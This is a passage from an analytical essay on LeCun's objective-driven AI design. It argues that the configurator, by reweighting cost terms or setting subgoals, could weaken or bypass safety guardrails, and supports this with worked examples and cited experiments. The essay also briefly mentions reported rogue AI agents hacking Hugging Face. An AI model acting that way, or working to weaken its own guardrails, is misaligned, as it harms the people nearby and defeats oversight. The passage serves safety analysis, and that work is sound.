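# Control over the configurator in LeCun's objective-driven AI as a point of failure

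## LeCun's proposed agent and the claim that it is safe by design

Objective-driven AI is a design for artificial agents that plan before they act. Such an agent predicts the outcomes of the actions it could take, scores those outcomes against a set of objectives, and carries out the plan with the best score. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who was then also chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed the design in June 2022. Some of the objectives describe the task. Others, which he calls guardrails, are meant to stop the agent from doing harm while it pursues the task. The design also has a module called the configurator, which adjusts the rest of the agent, including its objectives, for each new task.

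LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. Forlini (2026) notes in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried about the risks of AI.

LeCun (2022) sets out the proposal in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He does not claim to be the first to propose its ideas, and presents them as a way of fitting existing work together. He starts from how fast people and animals learn. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while a self-driving system may need thousands of trials to learn that taking a bend too fast leads to a bad outcome. LeCun attributes this difference to people having a model of how the world works, in which they can try things out before acting.

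LeCun supposes that the brain has a single world-model engine, which it reconfigures for each situation, and he designs his agent the same way. The agent can then use what it learns on one task for others. But it can plan only one complex task at a time, and it needs a component, the configurator, to set up the engine for each task.

### The modules

The agent has six main parts:

- Perception estimates the current state of the world from the sensors.
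- The world model fills in what perception missed and predicts the states that would follow from a proposed series of actions.
- The cost module turns a state, real or predicted, into a single number, which LeCun calls the agent's energy or "discomfort". Lower is better. One part of it, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired and rates the state as it stands, so that extreme heat or a nearly empty battery would score high for a robot. The other part, the critic, is trainable and predicts what the intrinsic cost will be later on.
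- The planner (LeCun's paper calls it the actor) searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost.
- Short-term memory stores states together with their costs, and the critic learns from that record.
- The configurator takes input from all the other modules and sets their parameters for the task at hand.

LeCun assumes that every module is differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change in a planned action would change the final cost. The planner can then adjust its actions in the direction that lowers the cost instead of trying actions at random.

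### One planning episode

Suppose a household robot has to carry a cup to a table. Perception produces a description of the current state, s[0]. The planner proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model works out the states that would result, s[1], s[2] and so on, each from the state and action before it. The cost module then scores every predicted state and adds up the scores:

$$F = \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s[t])$$

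Here C(s[t]) is the cost of the predicted state at step t, T is the number of steps the agent looks ahead, and F is the total cost of the plan. The planner changes the actions to lower F, the world model predicts the new outcome, and they repeat this until the planner settles on a sequence with a low F. The robot carries out only the first action, or the first few, then observes the world and plans again.

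In an invented example of how a guardrail works in this sum, the cost of each state is the remaining distance to the table in metres, plus 10 if the robot's arm is within reach of a child. The direct route takes three steps, with distances of 2, 1 and 0, and passes the child at the second step, so F is 2 + 11 + 0 = 13. A detour leaves distances of 3, 2 and 1 and avoids the child, so F is 6, and the planner picks the detour. If closeness to the child added only 2, F for the direct route would be 5, and the planner would pick that route instead. The guardrail is a penalty, so whether it changes the robot's behaviour depends on how large it is compared with the rest of the sum.

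This procedure is model-predictive control, in which a controller plans over a limited stretch of the future, executes the start of the plan, and then plans again from its new state. LeCun makes the same comparison, and says his agent differs from the classical version because it learns its world model and cost function, though the critic is the only part of the cost function it learns. Frequent replanning lets the agent correct for small errors in its predictions. For larger uncertainty, the 2022 paper has the world model produce several plausible futures when a single prediction is not enough.

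LeCun calls this process Mode-2, or planning mode. In Mode-1, the reactive mode, a trained policy maps the perceived state directly to an action without using the world model or the cost. The agent can train that policy to copy the results of its own planning. Practised skills then need much less computation, but no guardrail checks the action when the agent acts.

### "By design, not by fine-tuning"

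The formula for F does not distinguish safety from other kinds of discomfort, but LeCun does in his later lectures. His slides for a talk at Harvard, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), separate a task objective, which measures how far the predicted state is from the goal, from guardrail objectives, which he defines as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". His diagram attaches guardrail costs to the whole predicted path and the task cost only to its end, so a plan that reaches the goal but passes through a dangerous state should still score badly. Guardrails are most naturally read as terms of the intrinsic cost, because LeCun calls both immutable and the 2022 paper already lists fire and wielding dangerous tools among the things that should raise the intrinsic cost.

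LeCun makes the safety claim in one line of the lecture's list of what future AI needs: systems that are controllable and safe, "By design, not by fine-tuning." He used nearly the same words in a Paris talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, and added that fine-tuning is the method for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of data. Developers use it to make language models helpful and to stop them from giving dangerous answers.

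The two approaches differ mainly in when the safety mechanism operates. Fine-tuning works in advance, by changing what a model tends to produce. In LeCun's agent, the guardrail costs enter the calculation every time the agent plans, including in situations that nobody thought of during training. This engineering difference is the proposal's greatest strength.

His case against the language-model route is more mixed. One argument in the Harvard slides is that a language model, which writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, is less likely to be correct the longer its answer. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1%, that is about 37% for 100 tokens and less than 0.01% for 1,000. LeCun concludes that such models are not controllable and that only a major redesign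 could fix them. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and never corrected, and neither assumption holds for a model that checks and corrects its own work.

Part of the lecture is also out of date, because it lists mathematics among the things language models are bad at. At a round table in Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already built up, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

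LeCun makes a better argument in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google. He says there are infinitely many possible questions, so fine-tuning a model on the ones people commonly ask always leaves a long tail that the training did not cover, where a model that seemed clever can produce nonsense. He is talking about reliability, but the argument also applies to safety, since harmful behaviour could occur in the same tail. It should probably worry the designer of a guardrail as well, because somebody has to write or train the function that recognises a dangerous state, and that function will be applied to states its designers never tried.

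LeCun's statements leave it unclear how firmly he holds the contrast. *Ep 86*, a podcast interview that covers his departure from Meta, explains why he believes language models are intrinsically unsafe, according to its description. In Seoul, according to 박, he said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. The two statements are compatible if he means that fine-tuning works well enough for today's models but does not guarantee safety.

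### From Meta to AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to continue the research programme at his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), based in Paris. In his announcement, quoted in Fortune (2025), he described the goal as systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan complex sequences of actions. In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, from investors including Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and Eric Schmidt. Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) calls this the largest seed round ever raised by a European startup. LeCun is executive chairman, and Alex LeBrun, co-founder of the health-technology company Nabla, is chief executive.

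Nabla is also the company's first partner and gets early access to its world models. Fortune reported that Nabla wants to build health-care systems that the US Food and Drug Administration could certify. If Nabla seeks certification, the safety claim will have to satisfy a regulator. That may take a while, since LeCun told an audience in June 2026 that the company's applications would not arrive within a year.

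On its website, AMI Labs lists "controllable and safe" among the properties of the systems it is building, and says that its agents will plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails". In mathematical optimisation, "subject to" introduces a hard constraint, which every plan must meet even if breaking it would give a better result. The Harvard slides describe something weaker, a cost that the planner minimises along with the other costs. The company may be using "subject to" in its everyday sense. Its statement does not describe the design of the guardrails or mention a configurator.

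In an October 2026 interview with Fortune, LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about a recent run of incidents with rogue AI agents, including the July hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. He considered the incidents preventable and blamed poor human oversight and badly designed sandboxes, the closed-off environments in which developers run untrusted software. The agents, he said, were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do." This fits his broader view that a system pursues the objectives it has, so when it does damage, the fault lies in how people built it and set it up. In his own architecture, though, a module inside the agent does much of the setting up.

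### What exists so far

Researchers have built several of the parts, and the world model is the most advanced. LeCun prefers a kind called the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts an abstract description of the future instead of every pixel. *VJEPA* (2026) describes earlier work in which a JEPA was trained on internet video and then given a little further training on the effects of actions. In that work, a robot used the JEPA to handle objects by model-predictive control, without training for the particular task. Perception, world model and planner therefore already run together on real problems.

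The version with several levels of planning took longer to develop. *VJEPA* points out that LeCun's 2022 blueprint for it specified no learning algorithm or concrete training objective. *H-JEPA* supplied a training method in October 2026, in which each level of the model predicts further ahead and in more abstract terms than the level below. Planning with the full hierarchy outperformed planning with a single level and used a fraction of the computation.

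The cost functions in these planners are much simpler than the ones LeCun proposed. *WARP-JEPA* (2026), a paper from November on making such planning faster, writes out the standard version. At each level, the planner samples between 25 and 800 candidate action sequences and improves them over 30 to 90 rounds. It minimises the distance between the predicted end state and the goal, plus, in some cases, a term that keeps the lower level's actions close to those specified by the level above. The formula has no guardrail term. The second term's weight is 0.2 at the lowest level on two of the benchmark tasks and zero everywhere else. LeCun wants a configurator to set such task-dependent weights, but here the weight is a constant in the experimental setup.

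Nobody appears to have published a working configurator. That is weak evidence about what AMI Labs may have in-house, but LeCun's own recent work also suggests that one has not yet been built. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) cite the 2022 configurator as a proposal for specifying tasks flexibly, then propose their own controller, System M. It would monitor signals such as prediction error and uncertainty, switch the agent's other parts between learning and acting, and give them targets or internal rewards. They do not equate System M with the configurator, though the jobs clearly overlap. They call System M a blueprint that needs substantial further work, and say that modern AI still lacks any single controller of this sort. Partial versions do exist, including a 2017 system they cite by Hamrick and colleagues, in which a controller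 decided, based on the task's difficulty, whether to simulate outcomes or act on a reactive policy.

Dupoux and colleagues write that more autonomy in how a system learns makes it harder to guarantee that the system stays aligned with its intended objectives, and that people may need ways to audit, constrain or intervene in System M. As a co-author, LeCun has therefore endorsed the view that a controller of this kind could itself need controlling, but his 2022 paper includes no such provision in its description of the configurator. The 2022 paper requires the intrinsic cost to be closed to learning and external modification, to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour, but it also lets the configurator modulate that cost so that the agent behaves differently at different times. If guardrails are costs, this raises the question of what protects them from the configurator.

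## How the configurator changes cost weights and what stays fixed

LeCun describes the cost module with three short equations. The first splits the cost of a state s into two parts:

$$C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)$$

IC is the intrinsic cost, and TC, the trainable cost, is the critic. Each is a weighted sum of smaller terms:

$$IC(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i \, IC_i(s) \qquad\qquad TC(s) = \sum_{j=1}^{l} v_j \, TC_j(s)$$

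An intrinsic term might measure the charge left in a robot's battery, and a critic term might measure how many vegetables it still has to chop. The configurator sets all the cost weights, which are the multipliers u and v. If a guardrail is one of the intrinsic terms, its effect on the planner is its output times a weight that the configurator picks for each task.

LeCun wants the weights to be adjustable so that the agent can focus on different subgoals at different times. The intrinsic terms he suggests include standing up (for a legged robot), seeking human company, enjoying praise, curiosity, and avoiding overloads and power drain. Adjustable weights let one set of drives serve every task, even though the importance of each drive varies. For example, curiosity helps a robot learn how its surroundings behave, but it gets in the way when the robot is carrying boiling water.

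### What LeCun lets the configurator do

LeCun describes the configurator in a section about a page long and calls it the main controller of the agent. Some of the modules it adjusts may be transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. A transformer takes in a list of items called tokens and computes how they relate to one another. The configurator can change what the transformer computes, without retraining it, by adding a few tokens to the list.

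LeCun writes that perhaps the configurator's most important function is to set subgoals and configure the cost module for them. The module has two parts, the intrinsic cost and the critic. For the intrinsic cost, he suggests that the configurator only reweight the existing terms, because more complex modulation could make the agent's basic drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails." The critic can be far more flexible. LeCun imagines a transformer that measures how far the world is from some condition, such as a nut sitting on a screw, with extra tokens that specify the condition. The configurator could therefore make the critic measure almost anything.

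LeCun had therefore seen the danger, and his remedy has some merit. A weight is one number, so an engineer can log it, plot it and set an alarm on it. Changing it does not change which states the cost term treats as dangerous. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise says that keeping the modulation simple makes the agent easier to control and predict. It adds that LeCun leaves open how the configurator would learn to set the weights.

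But simple reweighting restricts only the kind of change, not its size. Setting a guardrail's weight to zero is a simple reweighting, and it removes the guardrail from the sum. LeCun gives no permitted range for the weights. His equations don't exclude a negative weight, which would make the planner favour the states that the guardrail penalises. A competent engineer wouldn't allow that on purpose, but would have to add a rule to prevent it.

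LeCun words most of this tentatively. He writes that reweighting the intrinsic cost "may be appropriate" and that one "can imagine" the flexible critic. In his list of what the proposal lacks, he calls the configurator the "most mysterious" of its poorly understood parts, since he has not specified how it would find a sequence of subgoals and set the agent up for each. The equations show what changing the weights would do, but not when a real configurator would change them.

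### Three things "immutable" could cover

LeCun writes in the paper that the intrinsic cost "must be immutable and not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)," which seems to forbid any reweighting. Whether he contradicts himself depends on what is supposed to stay fixed: the function that computes a guardrail term, the term's weight, or its influence on what the agent does.

LeCun's word "immutable" best fits the function, which is the rule that turns a state into a number. In the caption to his diagram of the cost module, he calls the individual terms ICᵢ(s) immutable, and a few lines later he says that the configurator determines their weights. In the configurator section, he calls the intrinsic cost immutable in the same sentence where he recommends reweighting it. He evidently means that training does not alter the terms.

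"External modifications" is harder to interpret. If it means changes from outside the agent, it forbids a person from rewriting a cost term but still lets the configurator, which is inside the agent, reweight terms. The paper contradicts itself if the phrase means changes from outside the cost module, because that would forbid the configurator's reweighting too. The first reading is more charitable, but it leaves the paper with a rule against editing the terms and no rule about what may influence their weights.

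That gap matters because LeCun's reason for the rule is to prevent "behavioral collapse" or a drift towards bad behaviour. If an agent that minimises its discomfort could also retrain the function that measures discomfort, the easiest solution would be a function that always outputs zero. Freezing the functions prevents this. However, if every weight u is zero, the intrinsic cost is also zero in every state, even though the functions haven't changed. So the freeze achieves its purpose only if something also limits the weights.

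A frozen cost function can still score the same situation differently over time, because its input is the state description produced by perception and the world model, which both keep learning. Byrnes (2023) criticises LeCun's account of the intrinsic cost in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, and asks in the comments how an immutable module is supposed to work on representations that change. A reader replies that immutability is a matter of degree, and that engineers would revise the intrinsic cost slowly and cautiously, and could also slow the world model's learning so that the rest of the system keeps up. That might work, but it would sacrifice some of the fast learning that is the architecture's main attraction.

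The 2022 equations let the configurator set the weight, but LeCun's later lectures are less clear. His slides for a 2023 talk at MIT, like the Harvard slides, define guardrails as immutable objective terms, and the definition doesn't mention weights. Taken strictly, a term in a weighted sum includes its weight, so an immutable term would have a fixed weight. One of the MIT slides weakly supports this reading by listing "Configurable" as a property of the trainable cost and not of the intrinsic cost, though the omission is thin evidence of a design decision. On another slide in the same deck, the configurator configures "all other modules", which include the cost. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the company's summary of the proposal, also lists the cost among the modules that the configurator sets up in advance.

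A guardrail has influence only if it can still change which plan the agent chooses. Freezing the guardrail does not guarantee this, because the choice also depends on every other term in the sum. Byrnes makes a related point about LeCun's list of drives, arguing that an agent with some drives that favour people and others that work against human control would be "torn", with no strong reason to expect the friendly ones to win. LeCun's agent would resolve that conflict by adding up the drives' costs.

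### A kitchen robot with a knife

A cooking robot has to wield a dangerous tool, which should raise its intrinsic cost by LeCun's account. Suppose its guardrail term is 3 when it uses a knife, and its task cost is 4 if it chops the vegetables now but 9 if it puts the knife down and waits, because dinner will be late. These numbers are invented, and each is a total for a whole plan. The guardrail term has weight u and the task cost has weight v.

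Now a child comes to stand beside the robot.

| Weights | Cut now | Wait | The robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 2, v = 1 | 2×3 + 1×4 = 10 | 2×0 + 1×9 = 9 | waits |
| u = 1, v = 1 | 1×3 + 1×4 = 7 | 1×0 + 1×9 = 9 | cuts |
| u = 2, v = 1.5 | 2×3 + 1.5×4 = 12 | 2×0 + 1.5×9 = 13.5 | cuts |

The robot cuts when 3u + 4v < 9v, or equivalently when u/v < 5/3. Doubling both weights doesn't change its choice, which depends only on their ratio.

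If the configurator reduces u from 2 to 1, it weakens the guardrail directly. If it instead raises v to 1.5, it only makes dinner more urgent. The guardrail weight stays at 2, as it was when the robot waited, but the robot now cuts. An engineer who checked the guardrail weights for tampering would see no change in this second case.

The example also shows why ordinary work needs reweighting. LeCun's description covers wielding a dangerous tool but doesn't mention who is nearby, so a literal version of the term adds the same 3 when the robot is alone. No single ratio works in both cases, because the robot needs u/v below 5/3 to chop anything when alone and above 5/3 when the child is there. The configurator has to lower the guardrail's weight for cooking and raise it again when the child walks in, so protection depends more on the configurator setting the weights correctly than on the guardrail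 itself.

A designer could reply that this is a badly written guardrail. The function receives the whole state, so it could penalize a knife only when a person is within reach, and its weight could then stay high for every task. For knives and children this is probably the right design, because it moves the judgement out of the configurator and into a function that people can inspect and test. But the designers must anticipate the exceptions. A robot that carves a roast at the table has people within reach the whole time, and so does one that assists a surgeon. For each exception, the designers must either make the hard-wired function more complicated or go back to letting the configurator change the weight.

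A better function also leaves the problem of urgency where it was. In general, suppose an unsafe plan saves an amount ΔT in task cost and adds ΔG in guardrail cost. The planner picks it whenever

$$\frac{u}{v} < \frac{\Delta T}{\Delta G}$$

Since ΔT depends on the task, a ratio that is safe for one task may be unsafe for another. If waiting cost 20 instead of 9, the threshold would be 16/3. The robot would then cut beside the child even with u at 5 and v at 1, because the total cost would be 19 for cutting and 20 for waiting.

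The configurator could produce the same result without changing any weight. LeCun lets it modulate the critic freely, so it could have the critic predict cost against a stricter condition, such as dinner on the table by six. If the task costs were then 6 for cutting and 13.5 for waiting, the totals with u at 2 and v at 1 would be 12 and 13.5, and the robot would cut. Another intrinsic drive could also change the choice. If waiting ran down the battery and added 1.5 to the original total for that plan, waiting would rise from 9 to 10.5 while cutting stayed at 10. Freezing u and v would therefore block one way of weakening a guardrail, but its influence on the robot's choice could still change.

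Any of these changes would take effect almost at once, because the agent replans after every action or two. If u drops from 2 to 1, a robot that has been waiting will pick up the knife in the next planning cycle. One reader of *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* pointed out that an agent whose cost function changes over time isn't maximising any single thing, so somebody could lead it through a series of choices that each look good under its costs at the time but together leave it worse off. Another answered that at any given moment the agent is still calculating which action is best by its current costs. Both seem right, but the second point matters more for a guardrail, since one planning cycle can be enough to do harm.

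The effects of a weight change may also outlast the task it was made for. The critic learns by predicting intrinsic costs that the agent has stored in memory, and in LeCun's notation the stored quantity is IC(s), the weighted sum. If the robot spends a month cooking with u at 1, the discomfort of using a knife will be stored at half the value it would have had with u at 2. A critic trained on those records will underrate the danger even after the configurator restores the weight, until it has learned from newer records. Storing each term separately, before weighting, would avoid this. LeCun's position paper doesn't discuss this detail, and an engineer could easily miss it.

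### The argument and its first three premises

The worry about the configurator can now be put as an argument:

1. Guardrails are cost terms.
2. The configurator sets the weights of those terms.
3. The agent acts on the weighted total.
4. Someone or something other than the designers can influence the configurator.
5. Therefore, someone or something other than the designers can disable a guardrail.

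The argument assumes that influence over the configurator extends to the relevant weights and can change them enough to disable a guardrail. This holds for the design as LeCun published it, because he specifies no limit on the weights, but a builder could add one. Premise 4 claims that someone could gain such influence, and whether that is true depends on who instructs the configurator and how it learns. The other three premises depend only on the architecture.

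The best objection to the argument that the configurator could weaken guardrails by lowering their weights is that guardrails don't have to be cost terms, and LeCun may not want them to be. In his MIT slides on dialogue systems, he writes that minimising the costs "gives guarantees", and on the next slide that guardrail cost modules "implement constraints". AMI Labs describes its future agents as planning subject to guardrails. A hard constraint has no weight to lower, so if LeCun has hard constraints in mind, the argument fails at its first step.

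Builders can impose safety as a constraint instead of a weighted penalty. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, does this at every step of the plan, using a JEPA world model, the type LeCun favours. Younger's reason is similar to the concern here. Younger argues that penalties trade safety against reward through a tunable weight, so they don't guarantee that the planner will select a safe path. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, also recommends that a planner distinguish reward, safety cost and constraint.

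LeCun's slides blur that distinction, though his wording is defensible in one sense, because a penalty with a high enough weight behaves like a constraint. In the kitchen example, any ratio above 5/3 leads to the same choice as a flat ban on cutting next to the child. But the guarantee lasts only as long as the ratio stays high enough for the task, so it still matters who sets the weights. Every guardrail mechanism LeCun has drawn is a cost, so the premise is true of the published design, though it could easily be false of whatever AMI Labs builds.

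The 2022 paper says, in both its equations and its text, that the configurator sets the guardrails' weights. But in later slides LeCun calls guardrails immutable without qualification, and he may now think of their weights as fixed too. This objection is hard to dismiss because the slides are more recent than the paper and deal with guardrails more directly.

If the guardrail weights are fixed, the argument still holds with a small change. The configurator must still set up the task cost, or it would have no function in planning, and the kitchen example shows that a heavier task cost can outweigh a guardrail whose own weight stays the same. So the premise can be weakened to say that the configurator sets the size of another term in the same sum as the guardrail, which is much harder to deny. Fixed weights would also bring back the difficulty of finding one weight on dangerous tools that suits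 both cooking and childcare.

Engineers have built a system that works roughly as the stronger premise describes, although it is for cars and lacks LeCun's kind of learned world model. Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026), in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, had a language model set the cost weights of a driving planner. The language model reads a description of the traffic scene or a request from the passenger, then gives each of six weights an integer score from 1 to 10. One of the six penalizes the probability of a collision. The software divides each score by the average of all six and multiplies it by a scale an expert chose, so a higher score for speed reduces the effective weight on everything else, including collisions. The language model cannot change a second, very large collision penalty, which applies when the probability passes a threshold.

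The weights changed with the passengers' requests, as one would expect. For "I am running late", the model scored speed at 7 and collision risk at 6. For "We are very late, please be quick", it scored them at 9 and 5, although nobody had asked it to give collision risk less weight, and it raised the target speed from 15 to 20 metres per second.

In reactive mode, the agent does not act on the weighted total, because a trained policy chooses actions without using any cost. In planning mode, the best objection is that behaviour may follow the weights only loosely. The planner's search may miss the lowest-cost plan. LeCun also allows the search to start from a policy trained on earlier plans, so good behaviour could persist even if the weights are set badly. Safety and the task also often favour the same actions, since a robot that crashes doesn't reach its destination.

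The driving results give this objection some support. When the passenger went from late to very late, the car's average speed stayed at about 3.5 metres per second because traffic determined how fast it could go. *SafeDojo* (2026), which used a world model to train a robot-arm policy, supports it too. In its tasks, removing the safety constraint also reduced task success, because shortcuts that risked a collision could block the arm, loosen its grip or knock the target object away.

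A more direct test changes the weight on a safety cost and holds everything else still. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, did this in a planner with a learned world model. A simulated robot had to cross an arena 10 metres square, with eight fixed obstacles and four moving ones, to reach a goal. At each step the planner sampled 50 candidate action sequences, used the world model to predict ten steps ahead for each, and scored them by the final distance to the goal plus λ times a risk term. The robot then carried out the first action of the cheapest sequence. Here λ plays the part of u, with v fixed at 1. Wang tried λ at 0, 1 and 5 with four different risk terms, and ran 200 episodes for each combination, with the same starting positions and obstacle layouts throughout. The share of episodes that ended in a collision was:

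| Weight λ | Distance to nearest obstacle | Time to collision | Learned collision predictor | World model's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 4% | 12% | 16% | 30% |
| 5 | 1% | 11% | 14% | 34% |

Lowering the distance term's weight from 5 to 0 raised collisions from 1% to 26%, with no change to the world model, the planner or the function that measures danger. This clearly demonstrates the premise, but the experimenter fixed the weight in advance, and no module inside the agent adjusted it during the run.

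Collisions did not rise evenly as the weight fell. For the learned predictor, cutting the weight from 5 to 1 raised collisions from 14% to 16%, a difference of four episodes out of 200 and well within the margin of error. Removing the weight raised them to 26%. This is consistent with the kitchen inequality, in which lowering u changes nothing until the ratio crosses the threshold for one of the robot's choices, and then that choice flips. A guardrail can therefore lose much of its weight without any visible change in behaviour, which is partly reassuring but also makes the loss harder to notice. Even at zero weight, about three quarters of the episodes ended without a collision, so disabling a guardrail does not always cause an accident.

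In the uncertainty column, by contrast, more weight went with more collisions. The world model's uncertainty had almost no correlation with how close the robot was to an obstacle in this arena, although engineers often penalise plans with uncertain outcomes on the theory that unfamiliar means dangerous. A weight only scales what its function measures, so protecting the weight does not make anyone safer if the function measures danger poorly.

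Wang's practical advice is to use the smallest weight that meets the safety target, because a heavier penalty stops the robot from reaching its goal without making it any safer. That is sensible for a fixed task, but in an agent whose task costs change from hour to hour, it would leave guardrail weights just above the threshold, where a modest rise in urgency is enough to outweigh them. *SafeDojo* points to the same trade-off in training. Its full method includes a safety weight that adapts as training proceeds. Without the adaptation, the robot completed more of its tasks (68%), but the share it completed safely fell to 46%, so roughly a third of its successes were unsafe.

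Martinez-Baselga and colleagues also report results for weights that did not suit the situation. They gave the language model two descriptions of a driver joining a main road from a ramp. The first put safety ahead of progress, and the model scored collision risk at 8 and speed at 3. The second said the car had already merged and should now accelerate, with no immediate risk of collision, and the model scored them at 5 and 7. The weight on collision risk relative to speed was therefore lower by a factor of 3.7 under the second description. Most of the change came from the speed weight, which rose to about two and a half times its earlier value after the averaging step, while the collision weight fell by a third.

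They then used the second set of weights for the whole manoeuvre, including the part before the merge, where another driver would not give way, and the car crashed. This was a single simulated scenario, and they chose the wrong weights deliberately to show why the weights should change with the situation. When they switched from the cautious set to the fast set at the right moment, the car merged safely. They attribute the crash to a cost function that did not prioritise risk, because the description had ruled risk out. They do not explain why the very large second penalty, which the language model could not change, did not prevent the crash.

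## How hierarchical planning sets subgoals and what guardrails at each level can miss

A badly chosen subgoal can lead to harm even if no cost weight changes. The configurator sets subgoals, so a mistake in choosing them, or a person who can influence the configurator, could cause the agent to bypass a guardrail without weakening it.

LeCun's agent needs subgoals because some tasks are too long to plan in one piece. His Harvard slides give the example of travelling from his office at New York University to Paris. An agent that sent its muscles one command per millisecond would need 36 million commands for a ten-hour trip, and no planner could search through sequences of that length or predict their results. LeCun notes in the 2022 paper that drivers can predict their car's path over the next few seconds but not much further ahead, because it depends on traffic lights, pedestrians and other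 cars. They can still predict roughly when they will arrive. Long-range prediction works if it leaves out detail, and Dawid and LeCun add in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) that keeping the detail may make the prediction worse.

LeCun therefore stacks several world models, each predicting further ahead and in less detail than the one below it. The agent plans with the top one first.

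### Planning on two levels

For the Paris trip, the agent turns a detailed description of its current state ("sitting in my NYU office") into an abstract one ("at NYU") for the upper level. The upper planner then searches for a few abstract actions that reduce the predicted distance to Paris, such as getting to the airport and then taking a flight. The agent can't carry out these actions directly, and LeCun describes them as conditions that the lower-level state must satisfy for the upper level's predictions to be accurate. For example, the prediction that the flight will get the agent to Paris holds only if the agent is at the airport.

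Each condition becomes a subgoal for the lower level. A cost module measures how far the predicted lower-level state falls short of the condition, in this case the distance to the airport. The lower planner minimises that distance by planning to go down to the street and take a taxi. With more levels, going down to the street becomes a subgoal too, and so on down to muscle movements. LeCun notes that the idea is old in control theory, where a simple servomechanism receives a target position and pushes towards it in proportion to the remaining distance.

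His diagram of the process has two upper steps, each covering two lower steps. It amounts to two searches, one after the other:

$$a_2^{*} = \arg\min_{a_2} \; C(s_2[4])$$

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a} \; \Big( C(s[2];\, a_2^{*}[2]) + C(s[4];\, a_2^{*}[4]) \Big)$$

Here s₂ and a₂ are the upper level's states and abstract actions, s and a are the detailed ones, and a star marks the planner's choice. The term C(s[2]; a₂*[2]) measures how far the detailed state at step 2 is from meeting the first condition.

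LeCun calls this procedure "top down and greedy", since the upper level commits itself before the lower level has worked out how to comply. Suppose the upper planner picks JFK airport over Newark because the journey is usually quicker, and the road to JFK turns out to be closed. The lower planner will then look for the least bad way to JFK, even if a train to Newark is about to leave. LeCun thinks it would be better to optimise the actions at all levels together. In its simplest form, that means a single search over the sum of the costs:

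$$\min_{a_2,\, a} \; C(s_2[4]) + C(s[2];\, a_2[2]) + C(s[4];\, a_2[4])$$

A joint planner counts the closed road against JFK when it chooses the airport, but it has to search more. With 20 abstract plans and 100 detailed plans for each, an exhaustive search scores 120 plans if the planner is greedy and 2,000 if it is joint.

### Who sets the subgoals

LeCun's paper gives two accounts of where subgoals come from. In the section on hierarchical planning, the upper planner finds them by minimising a cost. In the section on the configurator, the configurator identifies them and sets up the agent for each one. LeCun doesn't explain how the two accounts fit together. The difference affects safety because a designer can add guardrails to the cost function the upper planner uses to score subgoals, but the paper describes no such check on subgoals that come straight from the configurator.

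LeCun leaves the question of how the configurator would learn to find subgoals "open for future investigation." In 2022 he considered hierarchical planning largely unsolved. One of the few recent attempts he cited was Director. *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes this agent, which learns by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with rewards. One part of Director, the manager, picks goals inside a learned world model, and another part, the worker, tries to reach them without ever receiving a reward for the task itself. Director learned tasks in which rewards were very rare, and the researchers could see what the manager was aiming for by turning its goals back into images. Director thus learned to decompose tasks, but through reinforcement learning, which LeCun's Harvard slides recommend abandoning in favour of planning.

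Meta's robot planner, the video-trained JEPA mentioned earlier, followed LeCun's approach more closely. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues prepared it for planning with only 62 hours of robot recordings, but they supplied the subgoals themselves.

Zhang, Terver and colleagues, including LeCun (2026), tested the same planner without that help in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, giving it only an image of the finished scene. It failed in all 50 attempts to pick up a cup and put it in the right place. A planner that only minimises the distance to the goal gets stuck on such tasks because the arm has to move away from the goal before it can move towards it. The team then added a second level that generated its own subgoals, and the arm succeeded in 70% of attempts with the cup and 60% with a box. Success at opening and closing drawers rose from 30% to 70%.

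In that system, both levels use the same kind of description. *H-JEPA*, which LeCun also co-wrote, gives each level its own description, with higher levels more abstract, as the 2022 paper proposed. A simulated four-legged robot found its way through a maze in 18% of trials with one level of planning, 39% with two and 73% with three. Adding a fourth level did not improve the results.

These planners set their own subgoals, but they divide a task at fixed time intervals. In H-JEPA, each upper-level step covers twice as much time as a step on the level below, whether or not anything important happens then. A person would divide the Paris trip at the airport because the means of travel changes there. *FF-JEPA* (2026) learns more of the decomposition from people, by training a subgoal planner on successful demonstrations to predict which state should come next, but its subgoals are still a fixed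 number of steps apart. A planner trained this way would presumably learn the demonstrators' safe habits, along with any unsafe ones.

None of these experiments tested a guardrail, so evidence about guardrails in a hierarchy has to come from other kinds of system.

### LeCun's answer

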